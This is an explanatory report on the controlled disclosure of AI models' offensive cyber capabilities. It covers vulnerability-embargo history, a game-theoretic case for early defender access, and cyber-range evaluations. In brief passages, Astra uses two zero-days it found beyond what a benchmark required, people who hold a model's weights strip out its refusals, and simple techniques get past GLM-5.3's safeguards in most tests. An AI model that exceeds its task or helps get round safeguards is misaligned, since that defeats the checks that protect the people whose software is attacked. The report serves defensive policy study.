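# Controlled disclosure of dangerous AI cyber capabilities and the early briefing of defenders

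## Software flaws, exploits and what it means to disclose a capability

Controlled disclosure means telling chosen parties about a dangerous capability in a planned order before the public learns of it or can use it. For AI models, the pressing case is offensive cyber capability, meaning a model's ability to find software flaws, turn them into working attacks, or break into networks. Controlled disclosure became a practical concern in April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. A developer in this position has to choose whom to tell, in what order, and what to hold back. Much of the vocabulary for these choices, and a fair number of the habits, come from the older practice of security researchers reporting flaws they find in other people's software.

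### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. In late 2025, one was found in React, a free toolkit that very many websites use. The flaw was in the part of React that runs on a website's server and decodes requests from visitors' browsers. Anyone on the internet could send a specially built request, without logging in, and make the server run code they chose. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on CVSS, the usual scale of severity.

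At first the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. That changed on November 29, when the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta, which created React. The React team later published a timeline of what followed (React, 2025). Meta's security staff confirmed the report the next day. Triage is the term for checking whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. On December 1 the team had a patch, a corrected version of the code, and began working with hosting companies and other open-source projects to test it and put temporary protections in place. On December 3 the team released the patch to everyone and announced the flaw as CVE-2025-55182.

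That label is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a catalog number that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The four days before the announcement were an embargo, an agreed period in which those who know of a flaw or capability keep it private. This process of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details after an agreed time is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It is meant to help defenders, meaning everyone who can reduce the harm: software makers, network operators, security firms, government cyber agencies, and the maintainers of open-source programs, who are often unpaid.

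An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to cause harm or gain access. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, reports that the first real public exploit for that vulnerability appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, recorded the attacks using a block of internet addresses with no real service behind it, so any traffic that reached it was unsolicited. Their telescope also answered incoming connections, which prompted senders to deliver the attack itself. It recorded no React attacks before December 3 and a rapid rise afterwards, so the embargo probably held, at least against mass scanning. Attackers going after a few valuable targets would have had no reason to contact an empty address block.

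A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap." CyberScoop reported that days after the React fix was released, scans still found vulnerable code at more than 165,000 internet addresses, and attacks had affected over 50 organizations.

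The patch also helps the attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the mistake was. With open-source software, attackers can do this before any announcement. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a study of how to generate exploits from patches, traced the public fixes for 26,803 cataloged flaws. In 97.1 percent of cases, the fix was in the code before the flaw's CVE record was published, by a median of 18 days. The sample covers only flaws whose records link to a patch on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the figure does not apply to closed-source software.

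### Where the ninety days came from

Four days from report to patch is fast, and people have long disagreed about how long a finder should wait for a slower software maker. For over a decade, Google's researchers let the maker set the timetable. Project Zero (2019) reported that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore began giving makers 90 days, after which it published the details whether or not a patch existed. The deadline is meant to press makers to patch sooner, on the argument that attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers and can exploit them while a private report goes unaddressed.

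The choice of 90 days was a judgment call. Google (2015) described it as "middle-of-the-road" when it extended the deadline to the rest of the company. CERT, a coordinator (a body that receives reports of flaws or capabilities and passes them to the defenders who can act), allowed 45 days. Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120. By July 2025, makers had met the deadline for 95.5 percent of Project Zero's reports.

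In the remaining cases, Project Zero published a flaw with no patch available. It argued that a typical report describes one link in a chain of flaws, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a flaw of their own. This argument was reasonable while building exploits took scarce skill, but it has become much less convincing. Silvanovich now treats zero time between patch and exploitation as a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of attackers, and Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The cut is gradual because software makers objected that a sudden one would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a faster schedule, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January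 2027. Anthropic's reason was that the old norms were based on fixes at human speed and little chance of two people finding the same bug.

Shorter embargoes are also hard to keep. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes "Dirty Frag", a flaw in the Linux operating system. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed with the groups that package Linux for users to keep it secret for five days. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any of the groups had a patch ready. In oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list thread among open-source developers, Jeremy Stanley admitted being "sorely tempted" to assume that others can easily find any flaw that turns up in AI-assisted research, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Dahlman (2026) wrote in the same thread that these lists already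 limit embargoes to 14 days.

All of these people are trying to protect a head start, the time during which defenders have the information or the model and attackers do not. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for private disclosure of a flaw to produce one: attackers must not already know of the flaw, the patch must arrive before they rediscover it, and working backwards from the patch to an exploit must take long enough for users to update. Capable models make each of these conditions harder to meet, so Landolt and colleagues look for the head start earlier, in how a developer releases the model.

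### From a flaw to a capability

Davidson had only one party to notify, but a developer whose model can find flaws in browsers, operating systems and web toolkits has no single recipient, because the capability affects every software maker and everyone who runs the software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, put the number of vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing at more than 10,000. Each needs its own report, triage and patch, and each patch then spreads slowly across the machines that run the program.

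There is also no patch for a capability. The developer can train its model to refuse attack requests, or screen what users ask, but this closes only one route. The flaws remain, and anyone with another model or enough patience can still exploit them. A capability embargo therefore has no natural end. With React, everyone could agree that the flaw should be made public when the fix was, but there is no comparable event after which a developer can be sure the world is ready for a model.

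The same AI model can be used for attack and defense. Landolt and colleagues cite two results for Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that it was the first to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in from start to finish, and Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox. A flaw report is also useful to both sides, but it becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch. A model remains useful to both, including on software that hasn't been written yet.

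Other developers will almost certainly reach the same capability eventually, whereas a single flaw might never be rediscovered. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed model from February 2026.

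AISI cautioned that this did not predict how soon open models would match the much larger jump that came with Mythos Preview in April. By late September, about five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had also put GLM-5.3 close to the American models.

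### What can be disclosed, and what can leak

"Disclosing a capability" can mean releasing any of four things: the fact that the capability exists, the flaws the model has found, access to the running model, or the model's weights. A developer can release any of these without the others, and can also lose control of each separately.

Knowing only that a capability exists helps an attacker the least. Project Zero made a similar point about flaws, saying that it is of little practical use to know that somebody has reported a vulnerability in a given part of Android, because all complex software has vulnerabilities. News that a model can build exploits has somewhat more effect. Rival developers learn that it can be done, and attackers may hurry, but defenders also get a reason to prepare. The March 2026 leak about Claude Mythos revealed the model's existence before Anthropic announced it.

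A list of unfixed flaws is far more dangerous in the short run, since whoever obtains it has a supply of zero-days. But the supply is finite, and a leaked flaw report stops being useful to attackers once the maker has patched the flaw and users have updated.

A person with access sends requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. While the access lasts, they can look for new flaws in any software they choose. The developer can watch the requests, block some of them, and close the account to stop further use. These controls are imperfect, and an attacker keeps whatever the model has already produced.

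A model's weights are the numbers, stored in a very large file, that it acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model privately, where the developer cannot monitor its use or ban accounts. The model still has the refusals it learned in training, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often remove these refusals easily. AISI describes the loss of control as permanent, because copies spread and no one can recall them. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Open weights also help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models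 had declined to help.

A briefing tells defenders about a capability without giving them access to the model, while early access lets selected defenders use the model before attackers can. React's hosting companies got something like a briefing. They heard about the flaw two days before the public and, because they knew which flaw they were guarding against, could set up temporary protection for their customers' sites. The React team warned site owners not to depend on that protection.

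A briefing about a capability can rarely be as specific as a report of a single flaw. It might tell a bank to expect attacks sooner after each patch, and so to install patches faster, without telling it which of its programs is vulnerable. Early access to the model would let the bank, or preferably the maker of its software, search for the flaw. But each additional recipient increases the risk that someone will misuse or leak the access, and recipients also need staff who can check and repair the flaws the model finds. Briefings carry a milder form of the same risk. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties affected by a flaw, because it has seen such arrangements lead to more leaks, slower patching and inconsistent rules about who is included.

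### Earlier versions of the idea

Proposals to handle AI research this way predate any model that needed it. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings. They pointed to computer security, where people who find a flaw withhold exploits until developers can fix it. The report suggested sharing offensive AI research only among trusted organizations, which would use it to discover vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing took much this form eight years later. Another suggestion was to let customers use a capability through a central provider without seeing its technical details, which would give them access to a model without its weights. The report also proposed forecasting how AI would help attackers so that defenders could prepare. It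 presented all of these ideas as questions for further study and warned against using fear of misuse as a cover for commercial secrecy. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, two of its 26 authors, were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI tried a form of delayed release in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version out of concern that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in steps and the full model that November. Landolt and colleagues count this staged release among the early attempts at a compromise between publishing a model and withholding it. It is only a partial precedent for cyber capabilities, because the stages were based on model size and the delay gave nobody a list of flaws to repair, though researchers could use the time to work on detecting machine-written text.

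Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, a short statement from 2023, made the borrowing from computer security explicit by naming coordinated vulnerability disclosure as the precedent. It said that model developers need a "responsible disclosure process" for telling each other about significant risks they discover and how to remedy them. The statement tied this idea to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House and mentioned a pilot with other labs, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew what good practice would look like. The aim was to make the models themselves safer and harder to misuse. The process was for AI developers, though Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with governments. The statement gave no role to the makers of browsers and operating systems, whose code a later Claude model would be searching for flaws within three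 years.

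## Why advance warning helps defenders

Fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test that the patch doesn't break anything, ship it, and wait for users to install it. If both sides start on the same day and are equally quick at each step, the attacker finishes first. Advance warning can offset this by giving defenders a head start. How much it helps depends on how quickly each side works and on whether an attacker would ever have found the flaw.

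### How long to keep a flaw private

Economists studied when to disclose software flaws long before AI models could find them. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator that sets a protected period for a reported flaw and a software maker that decides when to release the patch. If the coordinator publishes immediately, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has a patch. If it promises to keep the flaw secret forever, the maker has less reason to fix it, since customers bear much of the losses from an attack. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make it hurry. The model doesn't give one number of days that suits every case.

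All of this assumes that finding and reporting flaws is worth doing in the first place. In 2005, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had questioned exactly that. Imagine a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If she reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and attackers use the announcement against everyone who hasn't installed it yet. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability p. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, until someone notices and the public phase begins anyway. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

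p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks cost half as much as the public ones, for example, p has to be more than two thirds.

To estimate p, Rescorla examined whether software runs out of flaws, in which case discoveries should slow as it ages. He used data on 1,391 flaws published between 1997 and 2002. He grouped flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000 by year, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. On the most favorable reading, half of the remaining flaws disappear every 2.5 years, but the data also fit no depletion. If the supply is practically endless, an attacker will almost never find the same flaw as the researcher, so reporting it mostly causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

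Rescorla also considered the case where attackers eventually find every flaw. Even then, most people would prefer an attack in several years to one now. If future costs are discounted by 3 percent a year to reflect this, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker costs at least 12 percent more than discovery by a researcher. Rescorla doubted the difference was that large, because secret exploits tend to leak and most of the damage comes later, while users are slow to patch.

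In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment reported somewhat more evidence of depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system, though a larger data set subsequently showed that the decline began later and was slower than the original analysis had predicted. Rediscovery also seems to have been uncommon. The research institute RAND estimated in 2017 that others find about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days each year, a figure cited by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, a review of AI capabilities in vulnerability research.

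AI weakens one half of Rescorla's argument. The 12 percent threshold assumes an average wait of about four years before someone else finds the flaw. If the wait is three months, the same formula gives a threshold below 1 percent, and reporting is almost always right. There are signs that the wait is getting shorter. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the web programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

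A stronger objection is that a model searching old code may find many flaws that no attacker would have found. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate from July to October 2026, with no sign that the supply was running out. Fixing some of these flaws does little for security unless attackers with similar tools would have found them too.

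Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, studied an attacker who must spend resources to search for zero-days. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes few resources, since the attacker will then strike even without publication. AI lets attackers search with few resources, which strengthens the case for fixing flaws but also means that keeping a flaw secret gives defenders less time. Landolt and colleagues therefore look for the defender's head start in access to a better model.

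### A game about release timing

The game's three players are a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer goes first and commits to one of three policies for a new AI model. It can release the model to everyone immediately, give the defender early access and release the model to everyone after a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both sides for the whole game. A player without the new model uses the previous generation. The developer chooses knowing that the other two will respond as well as they can, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

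The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing one week. In each round, each side tries one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. A side that fails can try the same step again the next week. Shipping a tested patch takes one round and always succeeds. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also try to build an exploit from it.

Landolt and colleagues estimated weekly success rates for five models. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the rate rises from 0.22 to 0.31 for finding a flaw, from 0.14 to 0.26 for writing an exploit, from 0.24 to 0.31 for writing a patch, and from 0.29 to 0.37 for testing the patch. The biggest gain is in writing exploits, where the rate nearly doubles.

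In Landolt and colleagues' model, a patch protects another 11% of machines each week after it ships, so full coverage takes about nine weeks. They based this rate on figures from the security firm Edgescan, which put the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. An attacker with a working exploit can strike every week, and the defender's loss from each strike equals the share of machines still unprotected. A loss of 1 therefore represents a week in which an attacker can hit every machine. Three weeks after the patch ships, a strike causes a loss of 0.67.

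Defender welfare is the negative of these losses, minus a small charge for each step the defender attempts. The developer's payoff is

defender welfare − 0.05 × weeks the model is withheld from the attacker

so the developer in this game cares about security but also pays for delay. Early access lasting 24 weeks costs it 1.2, and withholding the model for all 48 weeks costs 2.4. To solve the game, Landolt and colleagues work backward from the last week, finding each side's best move at every point, and then compare the developer's payoff across all possible windows.

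### The race for one flaw

The rates are easier to interpret as waiting times, since a step that succeeds with probability r each week takes 1/r weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 weeks to find the flaw and 1/0.26 weeks to write the exploit, about 7.1 weeks in total. The defender needs 1/0.31 weeks to find the flaw, another 1/0.31 to write the patch, 1/0.37 to test it and one week to ship it, about 10.2 weeks in total, so the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch ships.

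If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks, to develop an exploit. The patch now ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

These are averages, and either side can be lucky. The table below shows the same calculation for each model, along with the chance that the attacker has an exploit before the patch ships.

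| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Attacker ready (weeks) | Patch ships (weeks) | Chance the attacker is ready first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | 47% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 58% |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 69% |
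| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 45% |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the shorter path from flaw to exploit. But by their own rates, a defender with either of the two oldest models on average ships a patch before the attacker has an exploit, because those models are better at working on patches than at writing exploits. Attackers take the lead with Opus 4.5, and their lead then grows. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the rate for writing exploits rises more than sixfold, while the rate for writing patches rises about three and a half times. The case for early access therefore depends on how the newest models have improved, and it might not apply to a model that was mainly better at testing patches.

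Even with early access, the attacker has a 45 percent chance of being ready before the patch is. When the patch is ready first, it still takes another nine weeks to reach everyone.

In the full game, giving both sides the same model does not help the defender much. As the shared model advances from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare barely improves, from -13.79 to -13.22. Better models let the attacker start sooner and the defender finish sooner, and these effects roughly cancel out. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place.

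With early access, defender welfare improves from -13.22 to -9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. These figures appear to describe an attacker limited to Opus 4.6 for the whole game. A temporary window provides most of this benefit. With two flaws, the developer's best choice is a 24-week window, which improves welfare by 3.48 over immediate release and lowers attack frequency to 0.27. After subtracting the 1.2 penalty for delay, the developer's net gain is about 2.3.

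Because the rates are uncertain, Landolt and colleagues also tested 150 random sets of them for each of the four model upgrades, using a version of the game with one flaw. Early access was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the sets, depending on the upgrade. The share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where early access averted 23 percent of attacks on average. It was lowest for the smaller upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where early access averted 14 percent and defenders gained nothing in at least a tenth of the sets.

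### How much weight the numbers can bear

The preference for early access is more believable than the figure of 168 days. That figure assumes two flaws, and with only one the best window is half as long, at 12 weeks. The calculation becomes too large with more than three flaws, whereas Project Glasswing found thousands in code from many different makers. Landolt and colleagues say that the method identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

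The value used for the cost of delay has even less evidence behind it. No public data exist on what a week of waiting costs a developer, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 0.05, which is among those that make a window of intermediate length best. A higher cost shortens the window, and a high enough cost eliminates it. A developer that wanted to release quickly could therefore use the same game to justify doing so by claiming a higher cost, which outsiders would have trouble checking.

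The success rates are estimates by five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each copy read benchmark results and the developers' own documentation, then guessed the weekly rates. The random draws reflect how much the five disagreed, but not any error they all share. Shared errors are a real possibility because the experts are the same model with different instructions.

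The Mythos Preview rates imply about seven weeks from finding a flaw to shipping a patch. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser was faster, at 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026. Seven weeks is realistic for a very well-staffed team but optimistic for many others.

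A head start helps defenders even when patching is slow. If a maker needs five months to ship a patch, an attacker with Opus 4.6 will probably be ready first, and the maker will lose the chance to ship before any attack happens. But each week the attacker is delayed still means one less week of attacks on unprotected machines.

The game's rate for turning a patch into an exploit looks far too low. For Mythos Preview it is 0.29, which means an exploit takes more than three weeks on average. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours. The game's results barely depend on this rate, because the attacker's other route is about equally fast. But if attackers can turn patches into exploits within hours, releasing a patch starts the attacks, and the outcome depends mainly on how quickly users install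 it.

The game also has only one developer, so the attacker gets a better model only when that developer releases it. In reality, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. A 24-week window that began with partner access would have had almost seven weeks left at that release. Once attackers have an equivalent model, a developer gains no further head start by holding its own back, so the rival's release date limits the useful length of the window. Rival releases also count against withholding the model from everyone, since attackers would then get the capability from someone else while defenders were still waiting.

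The model's simplifying assumptions about the players bias its results in different directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, so the model makes the defender too strong. The attacker cares only about doing damage and never about the cost, so attacks are too frequent. The model also uses a single defender to represent everyone who needs protection. In practice, early access under Glasswing reached selected organizations, and the makers of much of the world's software were still working with older tools.

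Project Glasswing has provided some evidence on early access. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of the participating firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. In the six months after launch, the participants' vulnerability disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to those of the Chinese firms. The participants also did not get slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported, and the estimates exclude a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. This somewhat eases the worry that people would become the bottleneck, though the evidence covers only flaws that makers fixed and published.

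Attacks did not clearly fall. Both before and after the launch, the participants disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited fell, but mostly because the participants disclosed more flaws that nobody was using. Rescorla would have predicted this, and a successful head start would also look like this at first, since before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in the months after it. The data can't yet distinguish the two explanations. They are too sparse to detect a moderate change in attacks in either direction, so Mosk would probably have missed the 23 percent reduction from the game even if it were real.

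### What defenders can do with a briefing alone

The game has no policy in which the developer tells defenders what is coming but keeps the model to itself, though it offers some clues about what such a briefing could achieve. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates, those for testing and writing patches had the largest effects on both defender welfare and how often attacks succeeded. In the game these rates depend entirely on the AI model. In a real company they also depend on how many engineers are available, how much of the testing is automatic, and whether a manager has to approve an emergency release. A briefing could improve these steps, but this is an inference from the game, not one of its results.

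The effect could be fairly large. Suppose the developer withholds the model, so both sides are using Opus 4.6. Suppose also that a warned software maker doubles its weekly chance of finishing the tests, from 0.29 to 0.58. The patch then ships after 11.4 weeks on average instead of 13.2, and the attacker's chance of being ready first drops from 58 to 50 percent. Early access to Mythos Preview would bring it down to 45 percent. Doubling the speed of testing would be hard, but a maker could get part of the way by moving staff from new features to triage and testing for a few months, or by agreeing in advance on who can authorize an urgent release.

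A briefing could also help at the installation stage. Landolt and colleagues keep installation speed fixed, since access to a better model does not make customers install patches sooner. But much of the harm occurs at this stage. An attacker who is ready before the patch ships causes further losses, equal to about five weeks of full exposure, while users install it.

Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which half the machines were patched within 27 days when the software updated itself silently, compared with 41 days when users had to act. The same proportional improvement would cut the nine weeks in the game to six and save about one and a half units of loss for each flaw where the attacker was ready first. Early access to Mythos Preview gains about 2.2 units on average in the version with one flaw. The comparison is rough and assumes that everybody switches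 to faster updates, but it suggests that a briefing that changed how people patch could provide a good part of the benefit of early access.

This also affects who should receive a briefing. A hospital or a power company usually doesn't write the patches for the software it runs, so it would have limited use for a model that finds flaws in that software. But it does decide how fast to install patches, and installation is often slow. Patches for client software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of a company's machines. The telecom company Verizon reported that organizations had completely fixed only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. A briefing gives the people who run these systems a reason to shorten their approval process, turn on automatic updates and find machines that no one has been maintaining. Rescorla also recommended faster patching because it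 reduces the harm from disclosure regardless of how many flaws remain.

Defenders can start hardening systems against flaws that nobody has found yet. They can switch off features they don't need, which leaves an attacker less code to search, and separate parts of a system so that breaking into one doesn't open the others. In studies cited by Lbath and colleagues, removing unneeded parts of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, cut the code exposed to attack by 50 to 85 percent. After Chrome began to isolate websites from one another, reports of one type of flaw that crossed between sites fell from nine to two in six months. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for both measures as moderate and point out that no one has tested either against attackers using AI.

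The defensive measure with the strongest evidence is writing software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Google has been doing this for new Android code, and such errors fell from 76 percent of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. But a company that hears about a new model a few weeks ahead can't rewrite its software in that time. A briefing also doesn't help it find flaws faster. At the rates in the game, a software maker still using Opus 4.6 needs about four and a half weeks to find each flaw, while one with Mythos Preview needs a little over three weeks.

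## How a developer decides that a model needs controlled disclosure

A developer needs to know what its model can do before it can give anyone a head start, so it tests the model before release and compares the results with thresholds it has set in advance. OpenAI, which has published its procedure, sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests and makes the final decision itself, with some help from outside testers.

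### Tests on known flaws and on current software

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Models have improved so quickly that these exercises become too easy to be useful as tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one set in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later.

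Harder tests use flaws from real programs. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes three tests that each start by giving the model a description of a known flaw. One of these, CyberGym, has 1,507 past flaws, and the model has to write code that crashes the original program but not the patched version. A crash shows that the model can trigger the flaw, but an attack requires much more.

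ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how far a model can get in turning a flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' JavaScript code, with the usual security protections on. It tests for 16 abilities of increasing difficulty, up to running any code the model likes inside the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area where websites run. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, but the standard protections are off and the model gets no credit for partial progress. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so the highest possible score is around 65 percent. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4 percent. If OpenAI used the same conditions, that would be about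 two thirds of the highest possible score.

Old flaws are also weak test material because a model may have seen them, or even their exploits, in training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it didn't fully trust this result and had built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that set, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder. But while working on them, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit, which the benchmark did not require.

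None of the three benchmarks measures whether a model can find a flaw that nobody has described to it. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still left room for higher scores. Developers therefore also have the model search current software for flaws and ask experts to check what it finds. A true zero-day is strong evidence, because the answer can't have been in the training data. But it's difficult to compare models this way, since the number of flaws found also depends on which software the testers chose and how much they spent.

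### Simulated company networks

A break-in usually takes more than finding and exploiting one flaw. To test the whole sequence, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must move from machine to machine to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) describes the first complete solution. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

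In AISI's testing, Mythos Preview started with access to an undefended network and faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

The results also depended on the token limit. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the tester stopped too early. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, but Epoch AI notes that a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

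AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a more secure network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the totals at 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

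Three conditions limit what can be concluded from this result. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, there were again no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Turning off the safeguards is reasonable in a capability test because it shows what someone who stole the model or got around its refusals could do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. The other two conditions made the network easier to attack than a real one with the same design. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that Zero Energy was difficult, and the change since April is very large.

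### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company uses such results to make a decision. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, and a model can reach each in two ways.

A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from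 start to finish, given only a general goal.

Words such as "many" and "reasonably" leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it chooses beforehand a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask experts or outside testers to look more closely. It then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's products and revenue, makes the final decision to approve or reject them, under the oversight of a board committee.

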